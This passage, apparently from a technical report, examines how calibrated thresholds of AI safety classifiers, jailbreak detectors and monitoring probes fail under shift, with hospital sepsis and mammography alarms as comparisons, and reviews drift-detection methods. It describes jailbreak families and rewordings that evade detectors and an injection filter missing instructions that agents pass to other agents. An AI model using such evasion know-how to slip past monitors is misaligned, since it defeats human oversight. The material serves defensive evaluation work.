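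Other detectors missed the same family because they ranked it badly. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA. HiddenDetect had 0.090, which means it nearly always scored the attacks below harmless prompts. Neither detector caught any SAA attacks at the 5% cutoff. MTK caught only 0.2%, but its AUROC was 0.918, so it alone could catch most of the attacks at a lower cutoff, with a moderate increase in false alarms.

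Changing the reference prompts can also change which attacks a detector catches. MTK uses 800 malicious references. Replacing 200 of them with prompts resembling SAA and recalibrating raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who updates a detector to cover one attack therefore has to test the others again, even if the FPR is still on target.

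The study used only one curated dataset for calibration, and some detectors were adapted from published versions. The attacks were published prompts that no one had adjusted to evade these detectors, so a determined attacker might do better. The detection rates measure the share of attack prompts caught, not the harm prevented. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful information that someone could act on.

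### When the ranking collapses

Resetting a cutoff helps much less when a probe has learned something specific to its training data. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved probes between MSSBench and VSCBench, training them on one and testing them on the other. Both benchmarks pair photographs with requests to test whether a model recognises unsafe situations. The probes read activations from four layers in each of two open vision-language models. The researchers set the cutoffs for a 5% false positive rate on the original benchmark.

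| | MSSBench to VSCBench | VSCBench to MSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Realised FPR with the old cutoff | 55.0–79.5% | 1.7–13.6% |

The ranking was poor in both directions, although the two look very different. AUROC on the new benchmark was between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark. An operator who moved a probe from VSCBench to MSSBench and checked only the FPR could have concluded that it still worked.

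When Zhang and colleagues reset the cutoffs using harmless cases from the new benchmark, the false positive rate returned to between 4.2% and 5.1%. But the probes caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases, averaged over layers, while flagging cases at random at that rate would have caught about 5%. Even with cutoffs chosen using the test labels, the probes caught no more than 14.8%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%.

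A likely reason is that the labels in each benchmark correlate with features particular to its own photographs. The probes used only the image, not the request, and still predicted the labels of new images from the same benchmark fairly well. What a probe learns about unsafe photographs in one collection may be of little use in another. The calibration procedure itself worked, since cutoffs set for a 5% FPR produced rates of 2.2% to 6.7% on new images from the same benchmark.

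The experiment compares benchmarks with each other, so it gives little evidence of how far a probe would miss on users' photographs. The FPR after resetting also looks slightly better than it would on new cases, because the researchers measured it on the same cases they used to set the cutoff.

Rewording prompts can also worsen the ranking. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested Latent Guard, which uses a model's activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful, on 15 open models. Its AUROC was at least 0.998 on the kinds of prompts it had trained on. Its median AUROC was 0.62 on prompts reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. A classifier that only counts words and phrases reached 0.75 on the reworded prompts.

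Latent Guard's published cutoff did little better than guessing on prompts surrounded by jailbreak-style text. The share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to between 78% and 96%, depending on the model, compared with 100% for random guessing. Mishra and colleagues conclude that recalibration would mostly exchange one error for the other. They chose rewordings meant to mislead, so this is a stress test rather than an estimate for ordinary traffic.

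### A filter that mistakes copying for an attack

A cutoff that looked perfect in calibration can fail on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied DonkeyRail, a filter meant to stop injected instructions from spreading from one AI agent to the next. It scores a reply by how closely its wording matches the records the agent retrieved, since an agent that passes on an instruction often copies it. But legitimate replies also copy text, for instance when a user asks for a quotation.

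Xiao set the filter's cutoff using 192 legitimate email replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The filter flagged none of them. Xiao then tested the same cutoff on 192 new replies from each model, with differently worded requests and different record formats. The filter flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

The calibrated cutoff was also too strict. Luna wrote 19 replies that made the next two agents follow the injected instruction, a harmless piece of arithmetic, and the calibrated cutoff caught only one. The filter's default cutoff caught 11, but it also flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies. Sol never passed the instruction on, so the filter's detection rate on Sol's replies can't be measured.

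Both the cutoff and the ranking failed here. The AUROC for telling Luna's 19 replies from its legitimate ones was 0.64, and it fell to 0.53 when Xiao added the results of an earlier test. In that test, the calibration and test replies shared request templates, and the calibrated filter raised no false alarms but missed all 13 replies that spread the instruction. Better-matched calibration data would therefore have fixed the false alarms without making the filter useful.

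The request templates and record formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Half of the legitimate tasks involved quoting or reusing text, which is probably far more than in ordinary email, so the false-alarm rates don't predict those of an email service. The difference between calibration and testing still shows that a false-alarm rate of zero in 192 during calibration doesn't guarantee a low rate on new tasks.

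### Fewer false alarms but more misses

A realised FPR below the budget can make a filter look better when it has become worse. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm classifier on Reddit posts, with positive examples from a forum about suicide and negative examples from a forum for teenagers. They applied it to 20,000 logged prompts and responses from a language model.

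| | Reddit test posts | Language-model logs |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |

Zhang and Ren describe classifiers like this one as almost unusable in deployment because of false refusals, but this classifier's FPR fell, and the serious deterioration was in detection. The published rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 logged texts concerned self-harm, and that the classifier caught 32 of these, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms. Its precision fell to about 30%, but this does not show that it had become more prone to false alarms. About half of the Reddit posts were positive, so the lower base rate in the logs would alone have reduced precision to about 20% if both error rates had stayed the same.

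The topics, writing style and base rate changed at once. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers had another language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Detection fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate hardly changed, at 1.9%. Style may not explain the whole drop in detection, because at least one paraphrase also left out several sentences of the original post.

An operator watching only the flag rate or the FPR would have missed the problem, as with the Gemini probes that missed most attacks in long inputs. The study doesn't report AUROC or results at other cutoffs, so it can't show whether the ranking or the cutoff caused the problem. The results may also understate how hard the logs were to classify, because the study kept only texts on which all five annotators agreed.

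If harmful texts score lower than before but still higher than most harmless texts, lowering the cutoff will recover some detections. Something like this may have happened in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. Over all the test data, lowering the cutoff from the default of 0.5 to 0.01, the value with the best F1, raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. An operator wouldn't have had the labels needed to find that cutoff, so 0.848 is the best result in hindsight.

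### When other agents change the scores

Conformal prediction doesn't prevent these failures, because its guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, broke that assumption without changing the questions. They calibrated prediction sets for four small open models, each answering multiple-choice questions on its own, so that 90% of the sets contained the right answer. They then showed the models an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

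Conformal coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, fell from 90% to 74% when the other agents agreed on a wrong answer. It stayed at 93% or more when they disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer. The false consensus therefore raised the error rate from 10% to 26%. With a coverage target of 95%, the error rate rose by a similar factor, from 5% to about 14%.

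The cause was a change in how the model scored answers, not in what people asked. A common correction for distribution shift gives more weight to calibration questions that have become more frequent. It had no effect here because every question was as frequent as before.

With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under the false consensus was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma had been about equally confident in the right answers when they worked alone, but the other agents' opinions reduced Qwen's average probability for the right answer by 75 percentage points and Gemma's by 15.

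The overall figure also doesn't show how much further coverage fell on uncertain questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at questions where its confidence in the right answer was just above the limit for including it. Coverage on those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%.

This can make a system act on a wrong answer even if it acts only when the prediction set contains a single answer and sends all other questions to a person. Among the questions where false consensus changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, 12% of the sets contained only the wrong answer. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the share was 71%.

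The ranking failed as well as the cutoff, because the wrong answer often moved above the right one. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but mainly by adding more options to each set. The combined system could then act alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when nobody tried to influence it.

Hu and Su invented the conversations instead of running a real system of agents, and unanimous agreement on a wrong answer is close to a worst case. The experiment shows that the guarantee can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail because agents honestly disagree or make mistakes.

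### Thresholds that did transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues found that cutoffs transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, in either direction, than from Dolly to either one. ToxicChat and WildChat both contain prompts from real chatbot users, though the match wasn't exact. An operator without traffic of its own would probably do better to start from such data than from curated instructions like Dolly's.

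Model updates can also be harmless. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the false positive rate (FPR) stayed within a factor of two in seven of the 18 comparisons. Two later training stages of the open model OLMo-2 would each raise a 1% FPR to about 1.05% or 1.06%. The earlier stage that turned the base model into a chat model had multiplied the FPR by almost six.

The largest set of comparisons is in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which tested a probe for detecting when a model complies. It calibrated the probe in one of 20 subject areas and deployed it in another, covering all 380 ordered pairs. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. A cutoff set for a 5% FPR had a median FPR of 7% in the new area, but in about one pair in twenty the FPR was 26% or more. Gao's agent monitor, which reached 18.7% against a 10% limit, missed by an amount between these two. An operator deploying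 in a new area will probably see a small miss, but can rule out a large one only by measuring the FPR there.

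## What happened to fixed alert thresholds in hospitals

Hospitals have used predictive models with fixed alert thresholds for years, and they usually find out later which patients were really ill. Researchers can therefore count both missed cases and false alarms, which AI developers can seldom do. The best-documented examples are a sepsis alarm used across the United States and AI systems that read mammograms in Britain and Switzerland.

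### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Many chose 5 or 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

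Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They used the university's own cutoff of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but detected only 33% of sepsis cases. Its false positive rate was 17% and its precision was 12%, so staff assessing each flagged patient once would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction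 Model*.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cutoff, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher cutoff would suit ordinary doctors and nurses, and that each health system has to set its own. But a higher cutoff could not have caught any of the missed cases. The problem was mostly that the model ranked patients poorly by risk, which changing the cutoff cannot fix. Its AUROC, a measure of that ranking, was 0.63, while Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* cites Epic documents that give 0.76 to 0.83.

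Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 sepsis patients who did not get antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Sepsis is so deadly that making 38 checks to find one such patient might be worthwhile, provided that staff kept making them.

The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when evaluated only on data from before patients received any treatment or test.

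The model also performed poorly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same cutoff of 6 in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model alerted on 4.9% of patients, compared with 18% in Michigan, and caught 14.7% of sepsis cases. The median warning time was zero minutes. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, so Michigan's result was fairly typical.

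### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus and let hospitals tune the model to their own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done this tuning. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while that of the old model, which ran silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. For each health system, the researchers found the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

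| Health system | Cutoff | AUROC | FPR | Precision | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

Precision here counts each visit once, while the last column counts every score above the cutoff. Even after local tuning, the same detection rate required a cutoff of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cutoff, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

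At Michigan, the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the old model in the 2021 study, at the same false positive rate. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the new model's scores are unreliable then if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower detection to about 42%.

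Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert. This greatly reduced alerts, but precision stayed low. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### When COVID-19 changed the patients

In the spring of 2020, the patients changed while the model and the cutoff stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the original model's alerts at a cutoff of 6, including at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

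| | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 patients who had gone by the third week would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were in the hospitals.

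Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether those alerts were false. More than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have identified real deterioration. Those alerts could still have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to the alarm around bacterial sepsis.

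Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The pause stopped any useful warnings along with the false alarms. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones.

### Breast screening and the X-ray machine

In breast screening, a reader who sees something suspicious on a mammogram can recall the woman for further tests. The recall rate is thus a flag rate. (It has nothing to do with "recall" as another name for the detection rate.)

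In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 past screenings from north-east Scotland. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at the cutoff its vendor had specified in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled. The vendor had not tested Mia on the model of X-ray machine used for these screenings, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

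The vendor then computed a new cutoff from 16,204 local screenings, but Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines when their software was upgraded, on a different date for each. The monthly recall rate at the new cutoff was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed, and the radiologists reading the same images recalled about as many women as before.

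The vendor finally set one cutoff for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. The table shows the results on 45,444 screenings that were not used to set the cutoffs.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers caught, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original cutoff | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one cutoff per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Resetting the cutoff avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or roughly 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. The 303 cancers are those the screening service itself found. The recall rate was still above the 9% that UK standards allow, so local calibration reduced the threshold failure but didn't completely fix it.

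*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google ran its mammography AI at 12 sites in London. This was in effect a shadow deployment, since the AI's decisions did not affect patients. The researchers had set the cutoffs on older data, much of it from around 2016. In late 2023 the system recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cases about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

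Nobody yet knew which of the new patients had cancer that the readers had missed, so after about two weeks the researchers reset the cutoffs using the recall rate alone. They aimed to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the human readers' rate. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at one service, exactly two points above the readers' rate, but only to 10.0% at the other, more than five points above. Readers found 73 cancers during the deployment, too few to show how much the stricter cutoffs reduced detection.

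The X-ray machine probably contributed here too. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. So two companies' systems flagged too many images from the Selenia Dimensions.

A shared cutoff can also be too strict for one mammography machine and too loose for another. Blum, Morant and colleagues (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026) tested a third commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms, first with one cutoff for all machines and then with a separate cutoff for each.

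| Machine | Flagged, shared cutoff | Cancers caught | Flagged, own cutoff | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |
| All | 18.6% | 109 of 130 | 12.7% | 111 of 130 |

Separate cutoffs reduced the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third and caught two more cancers. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new patients, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms. The system still missed 8 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, and the researchers suggest that screening programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

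Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 mammography machines in the UK. There were seven models, each running between two and seven software versions, and many different image-processing settings. A screening programme that wanted a separate cutoff for every combination would soon run out of cancer cases for calibration. In Scotland, the vendor already needed 35 extra cancer cases to set the cutoff for the upgraded software.

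### Alarm fatigue

The evidence that too many alerts make hospital staff ignore them is weaker than the frequent warnings suggest. The 2021 Michigan study assessed alert fatigue by comparing alerting strategies, which shows how much work the alarm would create but not how staff respond to it. In the COVID-19 study, the evidence of overload was the nurses' complaints and the decision to pause the alerts. Neither study reports how often staff overrode or ignored alerts.

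A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told CAP Today that staff responded to "probably" 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. The hospital had earlier used a simpler rule based on general signs of inflammation, which nearly every patient triggered, and the doctor said everybody got "pop-up fatigue". Without a response rate for the old rule, we can't tell whether a more selective alarm helped. Epic says its model alerted on 27% fewer patients than such rules, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, but that figure doesn't measure how often staff responded.

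More research has examined whether having an alarm helps patients at all. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system than without one (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change. Most research on sepsis alerts is not randomised, though. Another review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, included 36 studies, of which only six were randomised and four involved machine learning. Hospitals often improve their sepsis care in other ways when they introduce an alarm, which could account for some of the benefit.

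These reviews compare alerts with no alerts, so they don't show operators whether raising an alarm's cutoff to send fewer alerts would save more lives. Staff probably respond better when more of the alerts are real, but the sepsis studies don't establish how much better.

### What carries over to language models

The mammography results probably carry over best to safety classifiers, which also depend on components that other people update, such as the software that extracts text from uploaded files or the model whose activations a probe reads. Updating one of these components can change the scores even when the classifier and its cutoff stay the same, as Shire and Kim found when they replaced the model under a probe. The software upgrade in Scotland did not affect the radiologists, so asking people whether the inputs look different may not reveal such a change.

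The error rates carry over less well, because sepsis and breast cancer are far more common than most serious misuse, so a misuse classifier with the same rates would have much lower precision. Hospitals can also tolerate a false-positive rate that would make a chatbot unusable, because a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to look at a patient, who continues to receive care, while a blocking classifier refuses the request.

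Hospitals also have much better data for resetting a cutoff than AI developers do. The Scottish calibration set included 200 confirmed cancers, and a developer would struggle to collect that many harmful requests by sampling ordinary traffic. A cancer that screening misses is usually found within a few years, and researchers can link it to the original mammogram. But when a language model helps someone do harm, the developer may never learn of it.

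An alarm can affect even the hospital outcomes used to judge it. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may therefore look correct because it prompted those orders, and a patient with untreated sepsis isn't counted as a missed case. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, so the bias was probably small. The problem is more serious for an AI developer whose reviewers see only flagged conversations, because they can't find any harm that the system failed to flag.

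Finally, the hospital thresholds failed because of new equipment, a new disease and differences between sites, without anyone trying to evade them. A misuse classifier has to cope with changes like these and with users who try to keep their scores below the cutoff.

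## Detecting that a deployed threshold has drifted

Live traffic is unlabeled, so an operator can't measure a threshold's current error rates directly and has to watch for signs that they have changed. The table lists four kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that takes the least work to collect.

| Evidence | Labels needed | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, overall and by segment | None | More false alarms offset by fewer detections; most missed harm when harm is rare |
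| All scores, compared with a frozen reference | None | Missed harm with ordinary scores; a change in what counts as harmful |
| Audited samples of flagged and unflagged cases | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Misses too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Delayed labels, such as appeals and incident reports | None from the operator, but they arrive late | Harm that nobody reports |

Relying on delayed labels does the most harm, because the errors have already had their effect by the time the labels arrive. These labels also reveal false alarms much better than misses, since users may appeal a block but have no reason to report a successful attack.

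### Tracking the flag rate

Suppose a classifier normally flags 1,000 of a million requests a day. If the requests are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 32. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, has limits three standard deviations either side of the average, which here are 905 and 1,095. The operator investigates any day outside them. Chance alone would put the count above the upper limit about once in two years. Real requests come in bursts from the same users, so estimating the standard deviation from past daily counts is safer.

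A control chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the average rose from 1,000 flags a day to 1,050, the daily count would take about 12 days on average to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) would detect the rise in about five. Each day the operator subtracts 1,016 from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The operator investigates when the total reaches 158. Subtracting 1,016 rather than 1,000 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, while a lasting rise of 50 still adds about 34 a day. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about every two and a half years.

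Neither method helps if the flag rate stays the same while the errors change. The classifier in the first worked example flagged 80 of 100 harmful requests and 45 of 900 harmless ones. If it later flagged 60 harmful and 65 harmless requests, the total would still be 125.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied a toxicity classifier trained on older online comments to newer ones. The share of comments it flagged fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. If the share of toxic comments stayed the same, false flags must have risen by about 1.1 points. A comparison of the comments' overall wording also raised no alarm. Tracking the share of comments that attacked someone's identity did raise one, but this relied on human annotations that an operator would have to pay for.

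When harm is rare, detections can fall sharply with little change in the total number of flags, even if false alarms don't rise to offset the loss. In the earlier example with 10 million requests a day, if detections fell from 90 to 10, total flags would drop only from 10,090 to 10,010, which is less than one standard deviation of the daily count.

Counting flags separately by language, product or input length makes local changes easier to see. If a group that sends 1% of those requests goes from 100 flags a day to 500, the total rises by only 4%. In the Scottish breast-screening data, the AI's recall rate jumped on a different date for each affected X-ray machine, so separate charts would have shown the cause more clearly. But each extra chart can raise false alarms, and a hundred charts with the upper limit described above would together produce about one false alarm a week.

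Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong, then ran separate CUSUM tests on the number of doubtful verdicts among passed and blocked requests. When harmful content slips through, doubtful verdicts can become more common among passed requests even if the block rate doesn't change. In simulated traffic, the researchers gradually increased the share of content from a new category of harm. The tests raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then roughly 400 such items had arrived and the category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. A real campaign might never reach so large a share.

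### Comparing scores with a frozen reference

A sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses all the scores, including those far from the cutoff. It works as follows:

1. The operator saves a set of scores from a period when the classifier worked well, and never updates it.
2. After each new request, the test takes the most recent scores, for example the last 100.
3. For every possible score, it compares the share of saved scores at or below that value with the share of recent ones. The KS statistic is the largest gap.
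4. The operator investigates if the gap exceeds a threshold, set by running the same test on unchanged traffic.

The test responds mainly to changes in the bulk of the scores. In the earlier example, where harmless scores rose by half a standard deviation, the FPR rose from 1% to 3.4%. The gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is only 2.4 percentage points at the cutoff but about 20 points in the middle. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports a comparison using 100-score windows, in which the detection threshold was 29 points with a reference of 100 scores and 19 points with a reference of 500. With the smaller reference, a shift that more than triples the false alarms would cross the threshold only if chance fluctuations widened the measured gap.

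Leong released the benchmark in June 2026 and has since revised it. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sources, most of them harmful. Combining the five sources with four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 repetitions gave 800 streams. In 694 of them (86.8%), the detector raised its first alarm after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 106 failures were all due to false alarms. With 100-score windows, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The table shows the average delay for each combination of classifier and source, over both window sizes.

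| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

These alarms show that the scores changed, not that the classifiers became less accurate. The streams switched from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so a classifier that correctly gave the new prompts higher scores would also set off the alarm. In the long-text condition, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so 200 of the 300 prompts were cut down to harmless padding, but the detector still raised an alarm in every stream.

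The short delays also depend on the new prompts completely replacing the old ones. In a simulation where only some prompts were replaced, the KS test detected at least 80% of the changes only once 20% of the prompts were altered. A CUSUM on the scores did so at only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. The simulation started each detector exactly when the change began, which an operator couldn't do.

Sandoval and Topcu also compared their method with a KS test on the classifier's scores. The KS test detected all 100 campaigns slightly later than their method did, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean streams, while their method raised 14.

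### A betting test

Checking a test after every request gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. A betting test limits the total probability of a false alarm, however long it runs. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the scores have changed.

For each new request, the operator computes p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The operator then multiplies the capital by

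1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is the bet, a number between −1 and 1 chosen before seeing the new score. A bet of −1 pays off when scores rise. If p is 0.1, the capital grows by 40%, and if p is 0.9, it shrinks by 40%. Three values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in a row would turn 1 into about 2.5. To cover falling scores as well, Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between bets in both directions and a part that doesn't bet.

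While nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

The capital tends to shrink during long quiet periods, however, and if it has fallen to 0.001, it must grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also describe a CUSUM version, which measures growth since the capital's lowest point, and a Shiryaev–Roberts version, which adds up the growth since every earlier point. With an alarm level of c, these versions guarantee an average of at least c requests before a false alarm, but they no longer limit the chance of ever raising one. A service that tests all 10 million of its daily requests would need an alarm level of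 a billion to guarantee an average of 100 days.

Vovk and colleagues tested all three versions on a dataset that switched from white wines to red. The median delay in detecting the switch ranged from 27 to 721 wines and depended much more on the score than on the version. The fastest score measured only how unfamiliar each wine's chemistry was, so it would also react to changes that don't affect a model's accuracy. *WATCH* (2025) extends betting tests so they can adapt to milder changes in the inputs.

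In Leong's tests, a related betting test detected all 120 changes and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams. With the same 500 reference scores, it took an average of 35.7 prompts to detect a change, while the KS test took 27.5. The guarantee for this version requires knowing the true average of the reference scores. Estimating that average from 500 scores raised the simulated false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%, just under the 5% limit.

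### Auditing both sides of the cutoff

Detecting whether the classifier's decisions have become less accurate requires labelled cases. Labelling flagged cases takes little work. If reviewers find that 396 of 400 sampled flags are false, and the classifier flags 0.1% of traffic, its false positive rate is about 0.099%.

Misses are much harder to measure. Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 unflagged requests is harmful. As with certifying a 0.01% false-alarm budget, reviewers would have to label 29,956 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find no harm in any of them. At 384 reviews a day, that would take one person 78 working days. If they found a single harmful request, they would need a sample of about 47,400.

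Even that test may be too weak, because if only 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, a classifier that catches nothing still meets the limit. To show that the classifier misses no more than a tenth of harmful requests, the operator would have to show that misses make up no more than 1 in a million requests, which takes about three million labels.

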